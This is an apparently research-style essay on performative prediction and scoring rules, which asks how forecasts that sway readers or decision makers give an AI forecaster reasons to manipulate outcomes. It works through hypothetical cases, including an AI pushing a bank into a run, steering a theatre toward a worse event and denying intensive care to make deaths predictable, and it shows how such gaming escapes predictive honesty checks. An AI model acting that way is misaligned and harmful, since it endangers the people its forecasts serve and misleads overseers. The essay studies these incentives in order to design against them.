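Other economic forecasts influence some listeners and not others. Chopra, Roth and Wohlfart (2025) gave US households different expert forecasts of house-price growth. Homeowners' spending did not respond, while renters who came to expect higher growth spent less. In an earlier experiment, Roth and Wohlfart (2020) found that professional forecasts of a recession changed people's consumption plans and stock purchases. Neither experiment measures whether such responses change the outcome being forecast, because survey participants are too few to cause or prevent a recession.

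### Paid to forecast a die that you report yourself

*Honest Lies* (Hao and Houser, 2011) gave forecasters an unusually good opportunity to exploit their influence. Participants assigned probabilities to the four faces of a fair four-sided die, and a quadratic scoring rule, equivalent to the Brier loss, set their pay. In the control group, the experimenter watched the roll. In the other group, the experimenter left the room, and participants rolled as often as they liked and then wrote down what they said was their first roll.

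Giving each face 25% paid $15.63 whatever the outcome. Giving one face 40% and the others 20% each paid $19 if that face came up and $14 if it didn't. Giving one face 100% paid $25 if it came up and nothing if it didn't. A participant in the unwatched group could therefore forecast a three at 100%, report a three whatever actually came up, and collect $25 with no risk.

Hardly anyone did. In the unwatched group, 95% of participants gave no face a probability above 50%, and their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Many then lied about the roll. Of the 52 whose forecasts favoured some faces over others, 71% reported a best-paid face, compared with the roughly 30% expected from a fair die. Hao and Houser estimate that 44% of these people told the truth and the rest reported whatever paid most. The liars gave up about $6 each, a quarter of the maximum, by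 keeping their forecasts modest.

So people distorted their reports a great deal and their forecasts almost not at all. Hao and Houser suggest that forecasts collected this way may be more trustworthy than economists had feared. But these forecasts looked honest only as statements about a fair die, and the scoring rule paid people according to the *reported* roll. By the standard of self-consistency, someone who announces a 40% chance of a three and then reports a three no matter what is wrong by 60 percentage points, while a brazen cheat who announces 100% and reports a three is exactly right.

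Hao and Houser (2017), in *Perceptions, intentions, and cheating*, offer a reason for the restraint. Having to announce one's own possibly dishonest action in advance can deter it, and independent evaluators are more likely to see the action as dishonest if it was announced first. Someone who forecasts 100% on a fair die comes close to admitting a plan to cheat. Training an AI to lower its Brier loss would not by itself give it a reason to avoid that embarrassment, so people's willingness to give up $6 may be a poor guide to what an AI would do.

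### A suspicious thermometer in Paris

Betting markets also pay for accuracy, with higher stakes. In April 2026, users of the betting site Polymarket twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, CNN). The temperatures came from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Each time, total betting was more than double the usual amount for a daily Paris temperature contract that month (*France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and then filed a complaint for tampering.

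Michigan Public (2026) reported that police were investigating and that one anonymous trader had made thousands of dollars. These reports establish only a suspicion of a crime. In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

Announcing a hot day still doesn't change the temperature. If somebody did heat the sensor, they bypassed f and changed the measurement that settled the bet. The guarantee behind proper scoring rules holds only if the public ignores forecasts and the forecaster has no other way to affect the recorded outcome. A newspaper's AI that can only print numbers meets the second condition more easily than an agent that can send emails, move money or edit the database where the outcomes are stored.

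A bettor also has different incentives from the newspaper's AI, which gains by making a bank run either nearly certain or nearly impossible, whichever is easier. A bettor who can buy a $1 contract on an unlikely event for five cents makes 95 cents by causing the event, but only five cents by betting against it and preventing it.

Rewarding a speaker for improving someone else's forecast has the same effect. Suppose a reader gives an event a 5% chance, and we score the reader's forecasts before and after the speaker's announcement against what happens. A speaker who announces the event and brings it about reduces the reader's Brier loss by 0.9025, while one who announces that it won't happen and prevents it reduces the loss by only 0.0025. Speakers who cause surprises therefore score highest under a predictive definition of honesty that uses actual outcomes in this way.

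### Language models

Testing whether a language model exploits its influence requires an experiment that both rewards accuracy and lets the model affect the outcome. Band and colleagues' trivia training and *AlphaBet* reward accuracy but give the model no way to affect the outcome. The same is true of *FutureWorld* unless somebody acts on its agents' forecasts.

In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models misled listeners, though no accuracy score rewarded them for it. This shows that a model can steer people, but not that it would learn to do so because steering improves its accuracy score. Rewarding a model for users' approval would not test this either, since users can approve of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

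A direct test could use the theatre appeal, with real or simulated donors, a response slope of about 0.5 and a self-consistent forecast of 60%. One copy of the model would train on appeals where donors read its forecast before giving. Another would train on appeals where they read it only afterwards and the chance of success is fixed at 60%. Both copies would be trained with the same Brier reward. A model that had learned to take account of its own effect would drift towards forecasting certain success in the first condition and stay near 60% in the second, a gap of up to 40 percentage points. At a slope of 0.1, the gap would be only about one point, and detecting it would require far more appeals.

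They should also record any other way the model can affect the outcome, such as messaging donors. Hao and Houser would have found almost no cheating if they had looked only at the forecasts.

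## Whether a different scoring rule can fix the problem

The newspaper can choose how to score its AI, even though it can't control how readers react to a forecast. Under the Brier loss, the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one can reach L/2. Under the log score, it never exceeds about 0.22L. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that push this maximum gap towards zero for yes-or-no events, though with serious drawbacks, and proved that no such rules exist for three or more outcomes.

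### Exponential rules

The limit on the gap was |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p). Readers determine f′(p), but the newspaper can choose a scoring rule that keeps the ratio G′(p)/G″(p) small.

An exponential curve keeps the ratio constant. Take G(p) = exp(Kp)/K, where exp(x) means e to the power x and K is a number the newspaper picks. Then G′(p) = exp(Kp) and G″(p) = K exp(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every p, and the gap is never more than L/K. The speaker's reward for announcing p is

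exp(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and exp(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it doesn't.

This is the idea behind Theorem 5. If the newspaper knows L, it can make the gap as small as it likes by making K large enough. If it underestimates L, the guarantee weakens only in proportion. For example, a K chosen for L = 0.5 allows twice the intended gap when L is really 1.

In the theatre example, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, the Brier loss led the AI to announce certain success. With an exponential rule, its best report is 0.6 + 1/K.

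| Largest gap allowed | K | Best report | Resulting chance | Stakes at 0.75 relative to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 148 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 268,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 72 billion |

### What the exponential rule costs

The last column of the table shows the problem. The expected penalty for misreporting a probability by a small amount x is about G″(p)x²/2. Under the Brier loss this penalty is the same at every probability, but under the exponential rule it grows with exp(Kp). With K = 50, if the penalty for misstating a 25% chance by one point is one cent, the penalty for the same error at 75% is about $720 million. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI trained this way could be much worse at forecasting events with a probability near ½ than events near ⅔, because the training would barely penalise its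 mistakes near ½.

Risk aversion is another problem with human forecasters. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the classic theory assumes forecasters are risk-neutral. Hardly anyone is risk-neutral about $720 million. One standard remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. But a chance can't go above 1, so the newspaper would have to shrink all the rewards, and a mistake about an unlikely event would then barely change the speaker's chance of winning.

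A two-sided curve gives the same guarantee with less variation in the stakes. Let G(p) be proportional to exp(K(p − ½)) + exp(K(½ − p)), which is flat at ½ and steepens in both directions. Its ratio G′/G″ also never exceeds 1/K in size, but with K = 50 the stakes vary by a factor of only about 134,000 between 25% and 75%. This approach begins to look usable when influence is weak. If L is 0.1, the Brier loss allows a gap of up to five points. A two-sided rule with K = 10 cuts that to one point, and the stakes vary only about sixfold between 25% and 75%.

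Theorem 6 shows that no scoring rule can avoid the exponential growth. In the proof, the public reacts against the forecast, so f falls with slope −L through some point p₀, the only self-consistent forecast. A speaker who gains from making the event more likely can do so by announcing slightly less than p₀. To deter this, G′ has to rise by at least a certain percentage over a short stretch of the scale. Since p₀ could be almost anywhere, G′ has to rise by at least that percentage over each successive stretch, and these increases compound.

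The theorem matters most for very tight tolerances. With L = 0.5 and a tolerance of one point, its lower bound on the ratio of the highest to the lowest stakes between 25% and 75% is below 1, which every rule satisfies. With a tolerance of a tenth of a point, the bound is about 650 million. So rules with a smaller ratio than the exponential ones may exist at the tolerances a newspaper would care about, though nobody seems to have found any.

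### An accurate speaker that still chooses the outcome

Suppose the newspaper accepts this drawback and applies an exponential rule with K = 125 to the bank. Since L is about 1.245, the gap between the AI's report and the resulting chance of a run can't exceed one percentage point. The AI's best report is then about 0.913, and the chance of a run after that report is about 0.908, so the forecast is accurate but the bank very likely fails.

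Like every strictly proper rule, this one favours an extreme self-consistent forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of G(p), and G is convex, so it is highest at one end of any range. The one-sided exponential curve always rises, so this rule favours the highest self-consistent forecast. Its mirror image, with 1 − p in place of p, favours the lowest. The AI then prints about 0.095, and the chance of a run is about 0.098. Both rules keep the AI within a percentage point of the true chance, but by choosing between them the newspaper decides whether the bank survives.

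A scoring rule that favors one outcome would almost solve the problem when a newspaper reports on a bank, because the newspaper knows which outcome it wants. If the same kind of rule were used for an election, whoever wrote it would be picking the winner.

Even when an event has only one self-consistent forecast, a small gap between the report and the event's chance doesn't imply that the speaker has left the outcome alone. In the earlier example, the only self-consistent forecast was 80%, but the Brier loss led the speaker to announce 0%, which held the event's chance down to 2.4%. An exponential rule with K = 97 keeps the gap within one point, and the speaker announces exactly 80%. Under the mirror-image rule with the same K, however, the speaker announces about 47%, and the event's chance is about 48%. When L is below 1, Theorem 5 also provides rules that keep the report close to the self-consistent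 forecast, but K then has to be L/(1 − L) divided by the tolerance. In this example, K would be over 3,200, and the stakes would vary by a factor with hundreds of digits.

### Three or more outcomes

Suppose an incumbent faces two challengers. If the forecast gives the challengers equal chances, the incumbent has a 60% chance of winning and each challenger has 20%. If the forecast puts one challenger ahead of the other, some of the trailing challenger's supporters give up. For every ten points of difference between the challengers in the forecast, the incumbent's chance rises by two points and each challenger's falls by one.

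The only self-consistent forecast is 60% for the incumbent and 20% for each challenger. Under the three-outcome Brier loss, the speaker does best by announcing about 64% for the incumbent and 27% and 9% for the challengers, even though the challengers' actual chances are still equal, at about 18% each. Announcing a false gap between the challengers makes the incumbent more likely to win and the election easier to predict, which lowers the expected loss from 0.560 to 0.545.

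With two outcomes, the newspaper could deter lies by making G″ large relative to G′, but this doesn't work with three, because the speaker lies about which challenger is ahead in order to influence whether the incumbent wins. Forecasts about three outcomes form a triangle, on which contour lines join forecasts that would earn the same if they were honest. A small lie along a contour carries little penalty as long as the contour is fairly straight. Making G steeper increases this penalty, but it increases the reward for moving events toward higher values of G by the same factor.

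The only defence would be contours that bend sharply everywhere, which no convex curve over the triangle has. At least one contour must enclose a circle of radius 0.2 in the middle of the triangle, and a contour that large can't bend sharply everywhere. This argument is the core of Theorem 7, which proves that for any L above zero there is some tolerance that no proper rule can meet for every response function.

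When influence is weak, Theorem 7 shows that an error of about 0.013L in straight-line distance is unavoidable, while the quadratic score guarantees an error of at most 0.82L. This leaves open the possibility of a rule whose guarantee is about sixty times better than the quadratic score's. The newspaper could also make the question yes-or-no again by publishing only the incumbent's chance of winning, but readers would then not learn each challenger's chance.

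### A flat fee and an audit

Chan gets rid of the reward for influence by not paying for accuracy at all. When the fine came on top of a proper score, the speaker still gained from a small lie. With a constant score there is nothing to gain. The speaker receives a fixed payment k and expects to pay a fine, so the expected reward is

k − c × D(p, q),

where c is the size of the fine and D(p, q) is the chance of failing an audit after announcing p when the true probability is q. The speaker can affect only D, and does best by announcing q.

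This works only under strong assumptions. The speaker has to care about the fine, and the chance of failing the audit has to be zero for a truthful report and rise with the report's distance from the truth. The audit therefore still presupposes the true probability. Chan has in mind cases like a financial institution whose documents a court could subpoena. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be an inspection of what it believes, which a predictive definition was meant to make unnecessary.

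Which probability counts as true also matters. Chan uses the one that would hold without any influence from the forecast. That agrees with self-consistency when the public drifts towards the forecast, but not in the election where a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite would have an 80% chance without any influence, the audited speaker announces 80%. The announcement lowers the chance to about 69%, so the audit has produced a forecast that is about eleven points too high.

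### The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues

Constant scores are the one exception to an impossibility theorem in Boeken and colleagues. It concerns a speaker who gives a separate forecast for each action that the listener might take, and its premises are fairly generous to the scoring rule:

1. Once the listener has chosen an action, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. A correct forecast therefore always exists.
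2. The forecast may affect the listener's choice in any way at all. The choice can be fully determined by the forecast, or every action can keep some chance of being chosen. The theorem covers both cases.
3. The score depends only on the outcome and on the forecast for the action that the listener took.
4. There is an outcome that is hard to predict and another that is easier, and some false forecast of the easier one. Honesty about the easier outcome earns the most, the false forecast earns less, and honesty about the harder outcome earns the least.

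The last premise holds for the Brier loss and the log score. If all four premises hold, then for some listener the speaker scores best with a forecast that is wrong even about the action taken.

The construction is a self-defeating prophecy. The listener takes the action whose outcome is easier to predict only if the speaker makes a particular false forecast about it, and takes the other action otherwise. An honest speaker therefore always has to predict the harder outcome, while a dishonest one gets the easier outcome and scores better even after the penalty for the false forecast.

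A listener who waits for one exact falsehood is contrived, but Boeken and colleagues also give an example with a more ordinary decision rule. In the theatre's terms, a gala would reach the fundraising target with probability 0.5 and a raffle with probability 0.25. The theatre holds the raffle only if the AI forecasts at least 40% for the raffle and at most 40% for the gala. If the AI tells the truth, the theatre holds the gala and the AI's expected loss is 0.25. If the AI lies and announces 40% for both, the theatre holds the raffle, which is half as likely to reach the target, and the AI's expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.21.

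Making the choice partly random doesn't fix this. If the theatre ignores the forecast a third of the time and flips a coin instead, the expected loss is about 0.24 for the honest forecast and about 0.22 for the lie.

This is consistent with Theorem 5, which requires a limit on how steeply the public responds. The theatre's response has no such limit, because its choice flips as soon as a forecast crosses 40%. No single rule works whatever the listener does, but there are proper rules for listeners who choose in certain known ways. Other designs restore the usual guarantee by assumption. For example, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) requires that an adviser's report leave the distribution of the scored outcome unchanged, as when the decision is made before anyone reads the report.

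### Scoring the error alone

To fix the problem, Boeken and colleagues drop the third premise. The problem comes entirely from the unpredictability term in the expected Brier loss, so they subtract that term. The remaining loss, (p − f(p))², is never below zero and equals zero exactly when the forecast is self-consistent.

The newspaper doesn't know f(p), so it has to estimate the error from outcomes. Suppose the AI announces the same p in n comparable cases, and the event happens in a share ȳ of them. The estimate is

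(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

The first term alone would be too high on average, because ȳ differs from the true probability by chance even when the forecast is right. The second term corrects for that.

Suppose the AI forecasts success with probability 1 for ten comparable theatre appeals and eight succeed. The first term is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the correction is 0.16/9, about 0.018, so the estimate is about 0.022. In the theatre example, each appeal has an 80% chance of success after a forecast of 1, so the estimate averages 0.04 over many such batches. For the self-consistent forecast of 0.6, it averages 0. The ordinary Brier loss favours the forecast of 1, with an expected loss of 0.20 compared with 0.24 for the forecast of 0.6.

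The estimate from any single batch is noisy. An AI that honestly announces 0.6 will see exactly eight successes in ten about 12% of the time, and its estimate will then be 0.022 too. Estimates can also be negative. Boeken and colleagues point out that noise doesn't affect the incentive, since a speaker who maximises its expected score cares only about the average. But because of the noise, a newspaper needs many batches to tell an honest AI from an exaggerating one.

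#### Why one case is not enough

With n = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would work either. A score based on one outcome takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected value is a linear function of the true probability q. The error (p − q)² contains q², so no linear function can equal it for every q. Two independent cases are enough, because the event happens in both with probability q². For two cases the estimate simplifies to (p − y₁)(p − y₂).

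So the method can't score a forecast of whether a particular bank will fail this month or who will win a presidential election, which are also the forecasts with the largest audiences.

Even with many cases, the estimate depends on the cases being comparable. The formula assumes that all the cases under one forecast have the same probability, and a speaker who decides which cases to group together can exploit that. Suppose five events are certain to happen and five are certain not to. An AI that correctly announces 100% for the first five and 0% for the others gets an estimate of 0. If it announces 50% for all ten, exactly half happen, and the estimate is −0.25/9, or about −0.028, which is a better score than it gets for being right about every event.

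A speaker who sees outcomes as it goes along can also improve its calibration record by lying. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe a run of fair coin flips followed by events that are certain not to happen and then events that are certain to happen. If more than half the flips come up heads, a forecaster who has been announcing 50% can keep announcing it for some of the events that are certain not to happen, until exactly half of the events it gave a 50% chance have happened. Its record then looks perfect, even though it lied about events whose outcomes it knew and could not influence.

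Gokul and colleagues prove that no calibration measure can both rule out every such trick and reliably distinguish calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. They can make the gain from lying shrink almost exponentially as the sequence gets longer, partly by adding a small amount of ordinary squared loss. But the squared loss would again give a speaker with influence a small reward for making events predictable. It may be simpler to collect all the forecasts before any outcomes are known. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared calibration error is truthful if the grouping of forecasts doesn't depend on the outcomes.

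#### What the speaker no longer has a reason to do

Subtracting the unpredictability also removes a useful incentive to do research, which McCarthy's contract gives the weatherman. In Brier's rain example, the forecaster who could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones had less than half the loss of one who always said 30%. If both are scored on error alone, the first has no advantage over the second.

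In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected score of zero. The AI no longer gains by causing a run, which is an improvement on every rule above, but it doesn't lose anything by causing one either. Something other than the score, perhaps a habit from earlier training, will determine which forecast it prints.

The indifference also depends on the AI knowing exactly how readers will respond. Suppose it covers ten identical banks and is sure that printing 0.9 leads to a 90% chance of a run at each. It thinks printing 0.1 leads to either a 5% or a 15% chance of a run, the same at all ten, but can't tell which. Printing 0.1 then has an expected error of 0.05², or 0.0025, while printing 0.9 has none. The AI would print 0.9, and about nine of the ten banks would fail.

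## Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

In Boeken and colleagues' pandemic example, every forecast of the number of cases is wrong, because policy makers introduce social distancing as soon as the forecast passes one half. But a forecaster could tell the policy makers to expect many cases without social distancing and few with it, and both statements would stay correct whichever policy they chose. A *conditional forecast* is a set of forecasts, one for each action the listener might take. The IPCC makes conditional forecasts when it predicts global temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution.

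### When conditioning works

A conditional forecast removes the loop if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listener's action. The probability of outcome y after action a is then the same whatever the speaker announced:

P(y | a, forecast) = P(y | a).

Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast-invariance*. When it holds, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, and the speaker doesn't have to solve an equation like f(p) = p. They also prove a converse. If all you know is which things can influence which, you can be sure a correct forecast exists only if those influences guarantee forecast-invariance.

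A conditional forecast can affect an option's chances of success even after that option has been chosen. For example, a theatre may have to choose between a gala and a raffle to reach its fundraising target. If the volunteers selling raffle tickets hear that the raffle has only a 25% chance of reaching the target, they may stop trying, making it even less likely to succeed.

Publicity can do the same. A regulator might ask how likely a run on a bank is with and without a deposit guarantee. A private answer can affect the bank only through the regulator's decision. But if a newspaper prints the answer, depositors can read that a run is 90% likely without a guarantee and withdraw their money before the regulator decides.

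The condition can also fail when the listener knows something the speaker doesn't. Suppose the gala has an 80% chance of success if a certain sponsor has signed up and a 40% chance otherwise. Both cases are equally likely, and only the theatre's director knows which is true. If the speaker forecasts 60%, the director holds the gala either way, and 60% of such galas succeed. If the speaker forecasts 30%, the director holds it only if the sponsor has signed up, so 80% succeed. The forecast affects the outcome only through the director's choice, but it still changes the success rate among the galas that take place.

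Finally, the listener may describe the actions too vaguely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant could influence them to order something cheap there.

### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose none of these problems arises, and the theatre holds whichever event has the higher forecast. As before, the gala would succeed with probability 0.5 and the raffle with probability 0.25. These numbers come from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which introduced the problem.

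If the AI is honest, the theatre holds the gala, and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the AI gives the gala a 20% chance and stays honest about the raffle, the theatre holds the raffle, and the AI's expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Under the log score, which Othman and Sandholm used, the same lie lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.562.

The AI has halved the theatre's chance of reaching its target. It correctly said that the raffle had a 25% chance, and its false forecast was about a gala that never took place. Anyone who applies a predictive definition of honesty will judge the AI only by its forecasts of events that happened, and will find nothing wrong.

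The lie earns a higher expected reward because the raffle is easier to predict. A *symmetric* rule treats success and failure alike, so its convex curve G, which gives the expected reward for honesty, is lowest at a probability of one half. An AI under such a rule has an incentive to steer the theatre towards almost any event over one with a 50% chance of success, even an event that is nearly certain to fail.

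Othman and Sandholm proved that if a listener always takes the action with the best-looking forecast, no symmetric rule can both guarantee that the listener takes the best action and give the speaker a strict incentive to describe that action honestly. An asymmetric rule might do both, but Hudson points out that someone then has to say which outcomes are better than others, which is one of the hard parts of aligning an AI with human values.

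The speaker can have a reason to lie even when the favoured action is harder to predict. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager choosing between two developers. The manager consults a *decision market*, in which experts forecast the result of each possible choice and earn money for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%.

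If the expert says so, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the market was already right about B. If the expert says that B has a 65% chance, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for correcting the forecast about A. That correction lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.1², or 0.01. The predictive definition also measures improvement, so it has the same flaw when we can score only the action taken. It rewards a speaker for steering the listener towards whichever action the listener was most wrong about.

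### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by having the listener choose partly at random. The listener gives each action a a positive probability d(a), which can depend on the forecasts, and divides the speaker's score by the probability of the action taken. The speaker's expected loss is then

Σ d(a) × loss(a) / d(a) = Σ loss(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the speaker expects the same total score as if the listener could try every action and score every forecast, and it can't raise that expected total by changing the listener's mind.

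Suppose the theatre holds the event with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other event 5% of the time. An honest AI has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. An AI that gives the gala a 20% chance has an expected loss of 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275, because the theatre occasionally holds the gala anyway, and the loss is then multiplied by 20.

The theatre loses little by this method, since holding the raffle one time in twenty lowers its chance of reaching the target from 50% to 48.75%. But a hospital using it would have to withhold from some patients a treatment it believed in. Hudson doubts that people could commit themselves to taking a terrible action because a random number generator picked it, and an AI that expects them to back out has its old incentive again. The listener also has to know the exact probabilities. Making the bad actions rarer doesn't help much, because training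 then needs far more data, and the payments grow without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't avoid the risk. Imagine two AIs that agree about every action except one that the theatre will certainly not take. Their honest reports differ, but nothing the theatre observes can show which AI is right. If one AI's honest report scores at least as well as the other's, the other AI could score as well by giving that report instead of its own. Honesty therefore can't be the uniquely best policy for both, and Chen and colleagues conclude that strict incentives for complete honesty require some risk of taking every action.

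One solution is to score forecasts of something the listener will observe whatever they decide. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each action, so the listener can take the best one. This requires good proxies for the consequences of actions the listener doesn't take. Another solution is to ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts for every action. In the journal version of their paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, a listener can get a single expert to recommend the best action without any random choice.

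### Paying the speaker in what the listener wants

If the speaker gains when the listener does, it has a reason to recommend the best action. Suppose the theatre pays its AI 2p − p² if the event it holds succeeds and −p² if the event fails, where p is the AI's forecast probability of success. An honest AI expects to earn q², where q is the true probability. That is 0.25 for the gala and 0.0625 for the raffle, so the AI expects to earn more if the theatre holds the gala and has no reason to misstate the gala's chances.

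This payment amounts to selling the AI shares in the event. By announcing p, the AI buys 2p shares that each pay 1 if the event succeeds, at a total cost of p². The price rises with each share, and the last one costs p, so an AI that buys until the price exceeds a share's expected value will announce the true probability. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that a scoring rule must work like this, with shares in the listener's utility, if it gives the speaker no reason to lie about either the best action or its result.

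Such a rule can strictly reward the speaker for the right recommendation and for its expected utility, but for nothing else. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected utility is the probability of success, so the theatre loses no information, but it loses a lot when there are more outcomes. Suppose a gala is equally likely to raise any of four amounts, while cancelling it would certainly raise nothing. If the theatre used the quadratic score on the forecast of the amount, an honest AI would expect a score of 0.25 for recommending the gala and 1 for recommending cancellation. Any reward for getting the details right favours recommending actions whose details are predictable.

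With several experts, the listener also has to forbid short-selling. An expert who could bet against the theatre would profit from recommending a failure.

Hudson objects that this approach requires the listener to specify their utility function. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since the theatre only needs to put a number on the outcome it actually gets. But the AI is then rewarded for anything that raises that number, including persuading the director that a dull evening was a success. Its reward also depends on what happens, which people hoped to avoid by building an AI that only makes forecasts.

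Boeken and colleagues recover the details by adding a small accuracy bonus. On a scale where the listener's utility runs from 0 to 1, the speaker receives

utility + Δ × (accuracy score for the action taken),

where the accuracy score is proper and also runs from 0 to 1. The number Δ has to be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. The bonus can then never make a worse action more attractive to the speaker.

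For the gala and the raffle, the gap is 0.25, so the theatre could set Δ to 0.2 and use 1 minus the Brier loss as the accuracy score. The AI's expected score is 0.65 if it is honest, about 0.62 if it exaggerates the gala's chances to 90%, and about 0.41 if it gets the theatre to hold the raffle.

This works only if the listener knows the size of the gap before hearing the forecasts. Suppose the gala is equally likely to raise nothing or $100,000, and the alternative is a firm offer of $49,000. The gap is now only 0.01, but the theatre still uses a Δ of 0.2. With the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the AI expects 0.65 from the gala and 0.69 from the firm offer, so it persuades the theatre to take the offer. But the bonus never exceeds Δ, so the speaker never gains by lowering the listener's expected utility by more than Δ.

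### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps an ordinary symmetric rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With two AIs scored by Brier loss, each AI's reward is the other's loss minus its own. If the theatre chooses a more predictable event, both losses fall by the same amount and the difference stays the same, so neither AI gains by making the world more or less predictable.

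The theatre also needs a way to handle disagreement between the forecasters. In Hudson's main version, the theatre believes the more favourable forecast for each event and then holds the event that looks best. The table shows what happens for various pairs of forecasts when the true chances are still 0.5 for the gala and 0.25 for the raffle.

| First AI: gala, raffle | Second AI: gala, raffle | Event held | First AI earns | Second AI earns |
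|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Gala | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Raffle | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Gala | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 | Raffle | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.25 | Raffle | −0.2025 | +0.2025 |

The proof that this works uses *equilibria*, sets of forecasts in which no AI can raise its expected score by changing only its own forecast. An honest AI never expects to do worse than its rivals, whichever event the theatre holds. Every AI can therefore expect at least zero by being honest, and since the scores add up to zero, each AI's expected score in equilibrium is exactly zero. So a set of forecasts is not an equilibrium if some AI could expect more than zero by changing its own.

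If both AIs understate the gala, as in the second row, either one could switch to 0.5. The theatre would believe the higher forecast and hold the gala, and the AI that switched would earn 0.09. If both overstate the raffle, as in the fourth row, either one could switch to 0.25. The theatre would still hold the raffle because of the other's 0.7, and the AI that switched would gain 0.2025. Neither pair of lies is therefore an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the theatre holds the gala and both AIs give it a 50% chance.

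Hudson's result covers any number of actions and outcomes and any two or more forecasters. It is consistent with Othman and Sandholm's theorem, which concerns a single speaker. A uniqueness theorem also shows that any symmetric rule that achieves this kind of honesty whatever the listener's preferences are must have Hudson's form. So training two models in the usual way, each on its own accuracy, won't produce the same incentives.

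#### The forecasts for actions not taken

Once the theatre has settled on the gala, an AI has no strict reason either to lie or to be honest about the raffle. Competition between AIs does limit dishonesty somewhat. If both AIs gave the raffle an absurdly low chance, one of them could instead announce just over 50%, get the theatre to hold the raffle, and win because its forecast was less wrong than its rival's.

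How much competition disciplines forecasters depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier loss, it has no effect in the raffle example. Even a forecast of zero has an error of only 0.0625, the same as a forecast of 0.5, so a rival can't gain by correcting it. Under the log score, a rival could gain by correcting any shared forecast below about 8%.

A theatre that wants better information about the alternatives can randomise a little. With competing forecasters, it only has to randomise among actions it would accept if it knew the truth, and honesty then becomes the only equilibrium for those actions. This is an advantage over Chen and colleagues' method, which requires some risk of taking the worst action. Hudson also considers a listener who always picks an action that the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about every action, but in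 practice forecasts always differ slightly, so a theatre following this rule would choose more or less at random.

Competition also helps with actions that are too vague, because it makes it practical for the listener to describe them in great detail. The diner can split all the possible meals into two halves, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better one and repeat, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand meals. The diner can even do it in one round by first asking an ordinary forecaster which meal they will end up choosing, then having the competing forecasters compare that meal with all the others.

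### The intensive-care example

In Hudson's motivating case, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

If the AI gives a single forecast, it cannot be correct, because any forecast over 70% leads to extra care and a true risk of death of 20%, while any other forecast leads to a true risk of 90%. The AI scores best by announcing exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care and at the higher risk of death. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that leads to extra care.

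Conditional forecasts alone don't prevent these deaths. An honest AI would forecast a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital would provide the care, and the AI's expected loss would be 0.16. If the AI instead claims that extra care raises the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it and the AI's expected loss falls to 0.09. About 90 of every hundred such patients would then die, instead of 20.

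With two AIs under joint scoring, an AI that made this claim would gain nothing from death being easier to predict. Its rival could announce 20%, and the hospital would believe the more hopeful forecast and provide the care. The rival would then win by a wide margin.

### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes from the action and eight background variables. A simulated listener with random preferences was more likely to choose an action the better the forecasts made it look. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the log score and let the training signal pass through the listener's decision, so a model could learn to influence the choice.

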